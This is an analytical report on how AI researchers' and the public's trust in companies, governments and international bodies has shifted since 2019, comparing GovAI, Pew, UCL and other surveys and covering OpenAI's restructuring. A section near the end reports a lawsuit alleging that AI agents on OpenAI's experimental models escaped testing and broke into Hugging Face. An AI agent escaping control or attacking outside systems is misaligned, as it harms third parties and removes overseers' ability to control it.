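Nobody appears to have published a survey repeating the 2019 trust question, so the only evidence of change comes from surveys that asked slightly different questions. In 2024, more than half of the AI experts in a large American survey had little or no confidence in US companies or the US government on AI. University experts were much more sceptical of companies than experts in business were, a gap that did not exist in the 2019 ratings. There is very little evidence since 2019 on trust in scientific organisations, the UN, the EU or militaries.

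### What a repeat could show

The clearest test would be to ask a new sample of NeurIPS and ICML authors the same question about the same organisations. A survey as large as the first would detect only fairly big shifts. A typical trust rating in 2019 had a standard error of about 0.07. If the new rating were equally precise, the standard error of the change would be about 0.10. The survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a change about 2.8 times that size, or 0.28 on the scale from 0 to 3.

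A bigger sample in the new survey would only partly reduce the uncertainty in the change, because the uncertainty in the 2019 ratings is fixed. Even if every eligible author responded, the standard error of the change would still be 0.07, and a change would have to be about 0.20 to have an 80% chance of being detected. A survey of that size could detect a fall in trust in OpenAI to Facebook's level, but probably not a fall in trust in the EU from 1.98 to 1.85.

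An average can also move without anyone changing their mind. China-educated researchers gave 15% of Tencent's ratings in 2019, with a mean of 1.59, while everyone else averaged about 0.54. If China-educated researchers made up 35% of a new sample and held the same opinions, Tencent's rating would rise from 0.69 to

0.35 × 1.59 + 0.65 × 0.54 = 0.91.

Asking the same people again would avoid this problem, but few of them might reply. When GovAI re-invited people from the 2016 survey in 2019, only 24% did. At that rate, about 26 of the 110 or so people who rated a typical organisation would rate it a second time. Suppose their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 between the two surveys. The standard error of the average change would then be

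0.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6) / 26) = 0.14,

which is less precise than the 0.10 from a fresh sample. GovAI would have to choose between a sharper measurement of the field and a blurrier one of individual changes of mind.

### GovAI's later surveys

GovAI's profile of Noemi Dreksler, the psychologist who used to lead its survey work, lists no second survey of researchers' trust, though its list of publications is a selection. It does list two waves of a survey of local US officials, in 2022 and 2023. It also lists a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, who overwhelmingly supported many proposed safety and governance practices, though an expert could endorse a practice without trusting companies to follow it.

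The best opportunity to repeat the 2019 survey came in May 2024, when a team led from GovAI surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. The sample was similar in size to the 2019 one and chosen in a similar way. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results, is about whether AI systems could ever perceive and feel things from their own point of view. Its main results cover forecasts, ways of detecting such experience, and policy, but include no trust ratings of particular companies or governments.

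The policy answers still give some idea of what researchers wanted governments and companies to do. Dreksler and colleagues also asked 825 American adults about the same statements.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagreed | 41% disagreed, 31% agreed |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
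| Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagreed | 70% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 59% disagreed, 17% agreed | 31% disagreed, 41% agreed |
| Developers should adopt safeguards now | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |

Each researcher saw seven of 14 statements, chosen at random, so about 290 researchers judged each statement, with a margin of error of up to six percentage points. Given that margin, researchers were evenly split on immediate regulation but clearly accepted that governments might have to regulate at some point.

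These answers are poor evidence of trust. A researcher could oppose a ban because they expect the government to enforce it badly, or because they want the research to continue. Another could support regulation despite having little trust in the government, if they trusted the companies even less.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whose expertise would matter in deciding whether an AI system had subjective experience. Most researchers rated the views of technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers as very or extremely important. This is consistent with the high rating for scientific organisations in 2019, but most people would want scientists' help with a scientific question regardless of whom they trusted to govern AI.

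### Confidence in the US government and companies in 2024

The most useful later survey is by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts between 14 August and 31 October 2024, and 5,410 American adults in August. To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences from 2023 and 2024. The experts had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI.

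Pew asked both groups how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the shares who had "not too much" confidence or none.

| Little or no confidence in | US adults | All AI experts | University experts | Company experts |
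|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% | similar to company experts | similar to university experts |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% | 60% | 39% |

If the experts were a random sample, each of their overall percentages would have a margin of error of about three points. Experts were clearly less sceptical of the government than the public was, by about nine points. The four-point difference between experts and the public on companies is less certain. Experts' views of the government and of companies were too similar to tell which they were more sceptical of.

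Pew weighted the public's answers to match the adult population, but it could not do the same for the experts because nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI. McClain and colleagues therefore describe the experts' results as representative only of those who responded. GovAI faced the same difficulty with non-response in 2019.

Experts were largely optimistic about AI despite their doubts about institutions. Three-quarters (76%) thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, while 55% had little or no confidence in US companies. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% must have held both views. Low confidence in companies is therefore a poor indicator of hostility to AI.

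More experts worried that the US government would regulate AI too little (56%) than too much, while 21% were unsure. About six in ten American adults also worried more about too little regulation. Experts can want stricter rules and still doubt that the government will write good ones, and the percentages imply that at least 9% of them did both. One expert at a non-profit, whom Pew interviewed separately, wanted only limited regulation so that the United States could compete, but found the idea of having no guardrails "wild".

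### University and company experts

The 21-point gap between university and company experts is too large to be due to chance unless one group was tiny, and Pew does not publish separate results for groups with few members. It also makes the overall figure of 55% depend on how many people from each sector answered. If nearly all the experts worked in one of the two sectors, the share at universities would be about

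(55 − 39) / (60 − 39) = 76%.

With equal numbers from universities and companies, the share of experts lacking confidence in companies would have been about 50%.

In GovAI's 2019 survey, academics reported more trust than industry researchers in the six American companies listed, the reverse of what Pew found in 2024. Giving each company equal weight, academics' ratings averaged 1.17 and industry researchers' averaged 1.04. The difference of 0.13 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.25 if the ratings were independent. A gap like Pew's should have been visible in 2019, because a group's mean rises by 0.21 if 21% of its members move up one step, from "not too much" to "a fair amount".

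This is probably the best evidence of change since 2019, but there are at least two other explanations. Pew asked about "US companies" in general, so people in business could think of their own employer, while GovAI's respondents rated named companies that were mostly their competitors. Pew also drew its company experts from 21 conferences that covered business and applications as well as research, and someone who presents a product at a business conference may think better of companies than someone who publishes at NeurIPS while working for one. The overlap between sectors in GovAI's sample matters less, because it could have hidden a gap between them but not reversed it.

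Experts in the two sectors held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so company experts' greater confidence did not extend to institutions in general. Familiarity with companies may have improved their opinion of them, or they may have chosen to work there because they already thought well of them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the 2019 and 2024 results cannot be subtracted

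Pew's answer scale looks much like GovAI's, but almost everything else about the two surveys differs.

| | GovAI, 2019 | Pew, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, in 27 countries | Authors and presenters at 21 varied conferences, all living in the US |
| Institutions | 21 actors, with companies named | The US government and US companies as a whole |
| Government's task | To shape the development and use of AI | To regulate AI |
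| Companies' task | To shape the development and use of AI | To develop and use AI |
| Standard | The public's best interests | Effectiveness (government), responsibility (companies) |
| Published result | Mean from 0 to 3 | Share with little or no confidence |
| US president | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |

The published results are the easiest difference to deal with. The mean and standard deviation of a rating from Zhang and colleagues limit how many people can have chosen each answer. If *x* is a person's answer, then *x*(*x* − 1) is 0 for the two lowest answers, 2 for "a fair amount" and 6 for "a great deal". Its average is therefore at least twice the share of people who chose one of the two highest answers. That average also equals σ² + μ² − μ, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, so

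share with at least a fair amount of trust ≤ (σ² + μ² − μ) / 2.

For the US government, μ is 0.94 and σ is about 0.74, which gives a maximum of 25%, so at least 75% of the people who rated it in 2019 must have had little or no trust in it. The same calculation gives minimum shares for the American companies. All these minimums are approximate, because the standard errors are rounded and some of the ratings were substituted for "I don't know" answers.

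| Actor | Mean in 2019 | Standard deviation | Little or no trust, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 0.76 | 40% |
| Google | 1.35 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Apple | 1.05 | 0.76 | 69% |
| US government | 0.94 | 0.74 | 75% |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.62 | 86% |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.61 | 93% |

The minimum for the six companies averages about 60%, compared with Pew's 55% for US companies in general. This looks like stability or a slight improvement, but it depends on which companies Pew's experts had in mind. Pew's 55% could represent a fall in trust since 2019 if they thought mainly of Google and OpenAI, but would be a large rise if they thought of Facebook and Amazon. They may also have thought of banks, hospitals and insurers that use AI, which were not on GovAI's list.

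Confidence in the US government seems to have risen more, because the share of researchers with little or none fell from at least 75% to 53%. Part of this drop is due to where the researchers worked. Those working in the United States rated their government 1.11 in 2019, and if the standard deviation of their ratings was 0.75, at least 66% of them had little or no trust in it. That leaves a difference of 13 points, and the 2019 figure is based on only 55 ratings.

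The wording could easily account for the rest. GovAI asked respondents to imagine the government strongly shaping how people develop and use AI, which might include building weapons or surveillance systems. Pew asked only about regulation. A researcher who distrusts the government as a user of AI may still think it can write rules for companies. The difference in standards could have the opposite effect, because someone might believe that officials mean well but doubt that they can regulate effectively.

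The change of president is another possible explanation. When Pew surveyed the public under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Opinions of companies hardly differed by party (60% and 59%). If AI experts lean towards the Democrats, they may have viewed the government more favourably in 2024 than in 2019 because they preferred the Biden administration, and less favourably again after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

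In a newer Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, five points more than in 2024, while the figure for companies was 59%, the same as in 2024 (The Next Web, 2026). Pew has not updated its figures for experts. Stanford HAI's 2026 report still relied heavily on the 2024 expert survey to compare American experts' and the public's views of AI's effects on society.

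### Surveys about risk, priorities and pace

Several other surveys have reached large numbers of AI researchers, but they mostly concern the technology. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Bao and colleagues, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. These groupings don't show whom the scientists would choose to control AI.

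O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of 475 AAAI members surveyed gave AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits priority over the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they aim to build AGI, so many AAAI members seem to disagree with these companies about priorities. That might lower their trust, although people can disagree with a company's goals and still think it is honest and careful.

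In a 2024 survey of more than 4,000 researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London found that only about 4% gave the concentration of power as their main worry about AI. Respondents could choose only one answer, so some of the other 96% may also have been unhappy with who held power.

In August and September 2025, 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities were interviewed about the automation of AI research. Twenty of them considered it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced systems for internal use. Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers must not cross. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive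 progress. This disagreement is about technology, but it could affect trust, because people who expect explosive progress will worry more about secrecy at the companies producing it.

By late 2026, support for slowing down appeared common. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Like the July petition, this result could reflect worries about competition, or a belief that the technical problems are hard for anyone, as much as distrust of particular companies. It also doesn't show which institution researchers would want to enforce a slowdown.

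Surveys of experts in other fields provide even less direct evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI's development, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. These experts were predicting how well institutions would cope, and few are likely to be machine learning researchers.

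### Which changes are likely?

Researchers' low to moderate trust in American companies as a group probably lasted until at least 2024. Pew's 55% is close to what the 2019 ratings imply for the American companies on GovAI's list, and only a large difference in wording or sampling could hide a large fall or rise in trust. But the views of people at universities and companies have probably moved apart, since the gap between them differs from 2019 in both size and direction.

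The evidence on the US government is weaker. Experts may have been somewhat more confident in it in 2024 than in 2019, but the survey question and the president had both changed, which could explain the whole increase. There is no comparable figure for experts since the 2024 election. Support for government involvement seems firmer than confidence in the government. Most of Pew's experts worried about too little regulation, and most of the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues disagreed that AI with subjective experience should never be regulated. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who eventually numbered 1,171, asked the US government to help with an international effort.

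Researchers could have lost trust in the UN and the EU since 2019 and still want countries to cooperate, so that request doesn't measure their trust in either. It is also unclear whether their trust has changed in scientific organisations, the Partnership on AI, the Chinese government and companies, or any military on the 2019 list.

Trust in individual companies could have changed a great deal without affecting the average. For example, if OpenAI's rating had fallen from 1.50 to 0.90 while Apple's and Amazon's had each risen by 0.30, the mean for the six American companies would be the same. A repeat of the GovAI survey could not measure a change in trust in Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and so has no 2019 rating.

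## Whom does the public trust now, and do researchers agree?

Americans would rather have independent experts regulate AI than have technology companies or a UN-run body do it. Researchers also rated scientific organisations above companies in 2019, but they trusted the UN far more than most companies. The American public seems to have moved towards the researchers' view of companies since 2018, although pollsters have changed their questions too much for the shift to be measured. Researchers and the British public disagree about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI, but people can think an organisation should be responsible without trusting it.

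### Independent experts, companies and the UN

Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project, provides the most direct comparison of institutions in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early October, it asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 48% picked independent experts outside the government and the AI industry, and 33% picked a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the UN, were each picked by 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options.

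The table compares these answers with answers to the 2018 public survey's question about managing AI and with researchers' ratings from 2019. The columns use different scales, so only the rankings can be compared across columns.

| Type of institution | Americans, 2026: among the three most trusted to regulate AI | Americans, 2018: at least a fair amount of confidence | Researchers, 2019: trust rating |
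|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts (2026) or scientific organisations (2018, 2019) | 48% | 38% | 2.12 |
| AI companies (2026) or technology companies (2018, 2019) | 21% | 42% | 0.98 |
| UN-run body (2026) or the UN (2018, 2019) | 21% | 28% | 1.74 |

In 2018, Americans had about as much confidence in technology companies as in scientific organisations. Among people with an opinion, 48% had at least a fair amount of confidence in each. Companies had a small lead among all respondents because more people answered "don't know" about scientific organisations (21%) than about companies (13%). In 2026, more than twice as many people picked independent experts as picked AI companies, which is much closer to the researchers' ranking.

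Some of this change is probably due to wording. "Managing" AI can mean ordinary good management, whereas asking whether companies should "regulate" it suggests that they would police themselves. "Independent experts" is also a more flattering description than "non-governmental scientific organisations", and the example of such an organisation in 2018 was AAAI, which few Americans would have known. Neither Navigator's experts nor the CERN-like body that researchers rated in 2019 had a name, a budget or past mistakes for respondents to judge.

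The public's view of the UN still differs from the researchers'. In 2019 researchers rated the UN 0.76 above the average technology company and 0.24 above OpenAI, the best-rated company. In 2026 Americans rated the UN level with AI companies. Navigator's political alignment is unlikely to explain the UN's low rating, because Democrats tend to favour the UN and a sample that leaned towards them would have overstated its support.

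The question's format may have lowered the UN's result, however. Someone could trust a UN body a fair amount and still leave it out because they trusted three others more. If the 83% who trusted at least one option had all made three choices, they would have made 249 choices per 100 respondents. The four options above account for only 123 of these, so about half the choices could have gone to other bodies on the list. The 21% is therefore a minimum for the share of Americans with some trust in a UN-run regulator.

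Independent experts also have public support outside the United States. In 2023 the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a poll by Deltapoll in nine countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Most respondents in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. This is weaker evidence than Navigator's, because respondents did not have to choose between experts and anyone else, and because testing a system gives experts much less power than regulating it.

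None of these figures covers the military, the actor on which American researchers and the public disagreed most in 2018 and 2019. Limited newer evidence on researchers' views comes from 2024, when O’Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers how governments should change their funding for AI in various fields. The researchers clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. This is consistent with researchers' earlier distrust of militaries, although someone could trust the military and still prefer to fund healthcare.

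### Large technology companies and the government

Surveys in 2026 differ on whether Americans trust the government or technology companies less. Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California report one in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). It covered 2,980 people in October through the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel. Of these, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is in society's best interest in developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government.

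A 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults found the opposite order, with more people distrusting the government than distrusting companies (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the table, the 2018 and Pew figures combine the two lowest answers, while USC's figures include only the lowest.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
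| 2018 public survey | Managing AI in the public's best interests | 60% | 45% |
| Pew, 2026 | Government regulating AI effectively; companies developing and using it responsibly | 67% | 59% |
| USC, October 2026 | Acting in society's best interest on data centres | 59% | 71% |

The disagreement between the two 2026 surveys is too large to be due to chance. Percentages in both the USC and Pew surveys have margins of error of about two points, while the gaps between government and companies are 12 and 8 points, in opposite directions.

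One possible reason is that Pew asked whether the government would regulate effectively, which is largely about competence, while USC asked about society's interest, which is more about motive. Americans may think their government is incompetent and large technology companies are selfish. But the 2018 survey also asked about the public's interest, and companies did better than the government then. Either opinion of technology companies has fallen since, or the subject of data centres made people think worse of them.

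The subject probably matters a good deal. People who live near a data centre may worry about electricity prices or water. A person who distrusts Amazon's promises about a local site could still expect it to develop AI reasonably well. USC's term "big tech companies" is also narrower than Pew's "US companies", which includes small firms and businesses that only use AI.

In 2018, 20% of Americans had no confidence at all in technology companies to manage AI, and 41% had none in Facebook to develop it. USC's 71% is still far above both. The distrust also extends well beyond people who dislike AI or support one party. Most Republicans and most daily users of AI distrusted large technology companies, although both groups were slightly less negative than other people.

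Researchers' ratings from 2019 suggest that they had the same low opinion of Facebook and Amazon but a better one of Google and Microsoft. The public hardly made such distinctions in 2018, and USC's results can't show whether it does now because the question grouped all large companies together.

### The EU, the US and China

In September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's report *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) presented a new Pew survey as a success for China. Laura Silver, Jordan Lippert and colleagues describe the survey, which covered 37 countries, in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). But the comparison CGTN reported included only 12 countries and regions.

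Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people for the whole survey between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). In the seven middle-income countries where it asked about trust, a median of 43% of respondents trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the US and 34% for the EU. The median is the share in the middle country when the seven are ranked, so in a typical country fewer than half of respondents trusted even China.

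A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gave nearly the reverse order for a different set of 25 countries.

| Regulator | 25 countries, 2025: trust | 25 countries, 2025: distrust | Seven middle-income countries, 2026: trust | Researchers' rating, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% | 1.98 |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% | 0.94 |
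| China | 27% | 60% | 43% | 0.38 |

The two columns of public trust do not show that trust in China rose by 16 points in a year, because they cover different sets of countries. If 45% of people trusted China in each of seven countries and 25% did in each of 18 others, the median would be 45% across the seven and 25% across all 25, even if nobody had changed their mind. Some of the difference may still reflect a real rise in trust. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had become more common in many middle-income countries over the past year, according to The News International.

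The inclusion of nine EU members among the 25 countries in the 2025 survey does little to explain the EU's lead. The median share who trusted the EU was 54% in the member countries and 48% in the others, still well above the medians for the US and China across all 25.

Researchers in 2019 ranked the actors in the same order as the public did in the 2025 survey. Their ranking differs most from public opinion in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, where people trusted China more than the US or the EU in 2026. Researchers who had studied in Asia outside China rated the Chinese government only 0.19 and the EU 2.23. These researchers may have come mainly from other Asian countries, such as India or South Korea, and they gave only about 20 ratings of each actor. Still, their ratings were closer to those of European-educated researchers than to public opinion in the four countries. Even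 researchers educated in China rated the EU (2.06) well above the Chinese government (1.30).

The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece in the 2025 survey, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. Stanford HAI found in several large surveys that Southeast Asians trusted their own governments most to regulate AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more sceptical. Researchers did not follow this pattern in 2019. Those with European degrees rated the government of the country where they worked 1.64, compared with 1.30 for those with Asian degrees, although many were rating a country they had moved to.

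Americans' answers also varied with Pew's wording. In the 2025 international survey, 44% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Pew's domestic surveys asked about the US *government* instead, and 62% had little or no confidence in it to do so in 2024 and 67% in 2026. The 47% is lower than both figures, so a steady loss of trust cannot explain the difference. People asked about their country may have thought of its courts, universities and states as well as the administration in Washington. Researchers rated "US government" in 2019, so the domestic surveys are the closer comparison.

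### Who should be responsible for safe use?

British pollsters have asked more about responsibility than about trust. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked the British public who should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. An independent regulator was the most common choice, at 41%, and its share was 58% in their next survey, in 2024–25. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, more than 75% of respondents to the later survey wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

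*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), which reports University College London's 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, finds that researchers and the public differ in their views on responsibility for the safe use of AI. The survey team took some of its questions from 2023 surveys of the British public. The share of the public choosing an independent regulator then rose by 17 points, so comparing researchers with the public in the later survey could give quite a different gap.

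People can disagree about who should be responsible for AI safety without disagreeing about whom they trust. They may assign responsibility to someone they trust, as patients do with a surgeon, or to someone they distrust, as residents do with a factory that they expect to leave a river polluted unless it is made to pay for the cleanup. Someone who wants AI companies to be responsible for safety could have either reason, and someone who chooses a regulator may simply believe that checking products is a regulator's job.

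A YouGov survey of Britons shows more clearly that people can hold AI companies responsible without trusting them. In every age group, between 55% and 58% said the AI company would be most to blame if an AI system went rogue and escaped its makers' control. Yet only around a quarter of respondents favoured industry self-regulation and voluntary codes of conduct, while 42% favoured independent audits of AI systems before release and 64% thought companies should be legally liable for damage.

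Two-thirds of the researchers in the UCL survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, which surprised O'Donovan and colleagues. "The people who create AI systems" could mean individual engineers, the companies that employ them, or both. The British public clearly prefers to blame companies. In YouGov's survey, only 10% to 14% of people under 65, and 21% of those over 65, thought individual researchers or engineers were most to blame.

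Accepting responsibility also doesn't mean that researchers want companies to be in charge. A majority in the UCL survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and only a quarter thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Researchers at companies and universities answered similarly about training data, much as the two groups rated technology companies similarly in 2019.

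Researchers' attitudes to the public may affect whom they want in charge. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, they wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that people could have a say in how society uses AI but less of one in what researchers develop. Similar shares of university and company researchers agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks. Researchers with that view would have a reason to prefer scientific organisations to bodies where diplomats or elected politicians make the decisions.

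### A global sample and one country's public

The UCL team found researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They identified 165,226 people who had papers in four AI-related categories from January 2020 to February 2024 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those invited, 5,318 people (5.3%) finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 (4.3%). GovAI's response rate in 2019 was 17%. With 4,260 respondents, random sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. Non-response could matter far more, because people with strong views about responsibility may have been more willing to answer.

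The UCL sample is broader than GovAI's. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and a paper on arXiv does not have to be accepted by a leading conference. About three-quarters of UCL's respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI. The two samples are similar in other ways. In UCL's, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

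Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. Comparing them with the British public therefore mixes differences between countries with differences between experts and everyone else. The team found no substantial difference between the answers of researchers in the UK and those of other researchers on the major issues, but only about 410 respondents were in the UK, so the check could have missed differences of a few points. Education and gender are harder to rule out as explanations for differences between the researchers and the public, because 71% of the researchers had PhDs and most were men.

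"Don't know" answers can also create a false gap. For example, 47% of university researchers and 37% of the British public thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their work. But 25% of the public had no opinion, compared with 5% of researchers. Among people with an opinion, the shares are

47 / 0.95 ≈ 49% of university researchers

37 / 0.75 ≈ 49% of the public.

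The apparent ten-point difference disappears. Comparisons of researchers' and the public's views on responsibility need the same check, because the public is probably less sure what a regulator or an AI company does.

### Independent experts and scientific bodies

The public's preference for independent experts and regulators only partly matches researchers' trust in scientific organisations. GovAI's 2019 survey did not ask researchers about an independent regulator, so we can't tell whether they trusted one more than AAAI or the EU. Regulators get their legal powers, and often their money and leadership, from the government. The British results are therefore good evidence that people want someone other than companies to oversee AI, but not that they want scientists to do it.

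Navigator's results fit the researchers' preference better. Many of the university researchers who answered GovAI's survey would count as experts outside government and the AI industry. A scientific association such as AAAI might not, because Navigator's respondents wanted experts to be independent of AI companies, and some AAAI members work for those companies.

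## How have the rated institutions changed since 2019?

Several organisations that researchers rated in 2019 now have a different legal form, different powers or owners with different plans, so the old ratings may describe them poorly. OpenAI has changed most. Of the five bodies that researchers trusted most, only the European Union has gained substantial legal power over AI. Without a repeat of the 2019 survey, any estimate of how these changes have affected trust is a judgement.

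### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and the non-profit kept control of its capped-profit subsidiary. The cap limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would receive anything above it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit would have held shares in it. The plan led to legal challenges, including one from co-founder Elon Musk, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a revised plan that kept the non-profit in control but abolished the cap.

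OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new structure the company announced on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the new corporation and can replace them at any time. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

The end of the cap matters most if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable. If its value rose by $100 billion after every investor had reached the cap, the non-profit would have received all of it under the 2019 design, but the Foundation's 26% stake would now gain only $26 billion. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up part of the difference. At lower values, the Foundation could do better under the new arrangement because it owns its stake from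 the start.

In 2019, GovAI asked researchers to judge an extreme case in which OpenAI could strongly shape advanced AI. A researcher who rated OpenAI highly because of its profit cap would have less reason to do so now, but one who cared more about who appoints the board might not change their rating.

The Foundation's control also depends on how independent its directors are. At the time of the deal it had eight, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven of them also sat on the corporation's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee and attends the corporation's board meetings without a vote. A second director was due to leave the corporation's board within a year, which would leave six of the eight on both boards.

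Some terms of the deal could raise trust. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments, including the non-profit's right to veto new model releases. The Foundation also promised $25 billion for work on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent little of the money it promised. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.16% of the promised sum. The Foundation had held its new stake for only two months of that year, so the 2026 figures will be a fairer test.

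EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked California's attorney general in May 2026 to revisit the restructuring agreement. The coalition argued that evidence from Musk's lawsuit against Altman showed OpenAI abandoning its charitable mission for profit (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock market listing, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). OpenAI had not set a date and said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. A listing would require it to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, which would help outsiders check its claims. It would also bring in many more shareholders, who may care only about returns.

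### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

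California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. The state seeks civil penalties and a court order to stop the dangerous practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each incident was, and how many incidents other companies had. California says the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified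 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The effect on researchers' trust would depend on whose account they believed. GovAI's question was mainly about motives. A researcher who saw the break-in as an honest technical failure could still think OpenAI meant well, while one who accepted California's account would have reason to doubt OpenAI's integrity. Researchers who agreed with Pusateri that every laboratory has the same problem might lower their ratings of all the companies, leaving OpenAI's rank unchanged.

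OpenAI's response could also have raised or lowered trust. About a week after the incident became public, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing the company for details. OpenAI promised a public technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by its safety and security committee.

That committee belongs to the Foundation, which California is suing along with the corporation. The case therefore tests the part of OpenAI's structure meant to protect the public. The veto over releases could not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were running on models that OpenAI had not released.

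Pew's survey of AI experts ended a year before the restructuring and 21 months before the break-in, so its results reflect neither.

### Google, Facebook and the newer developers

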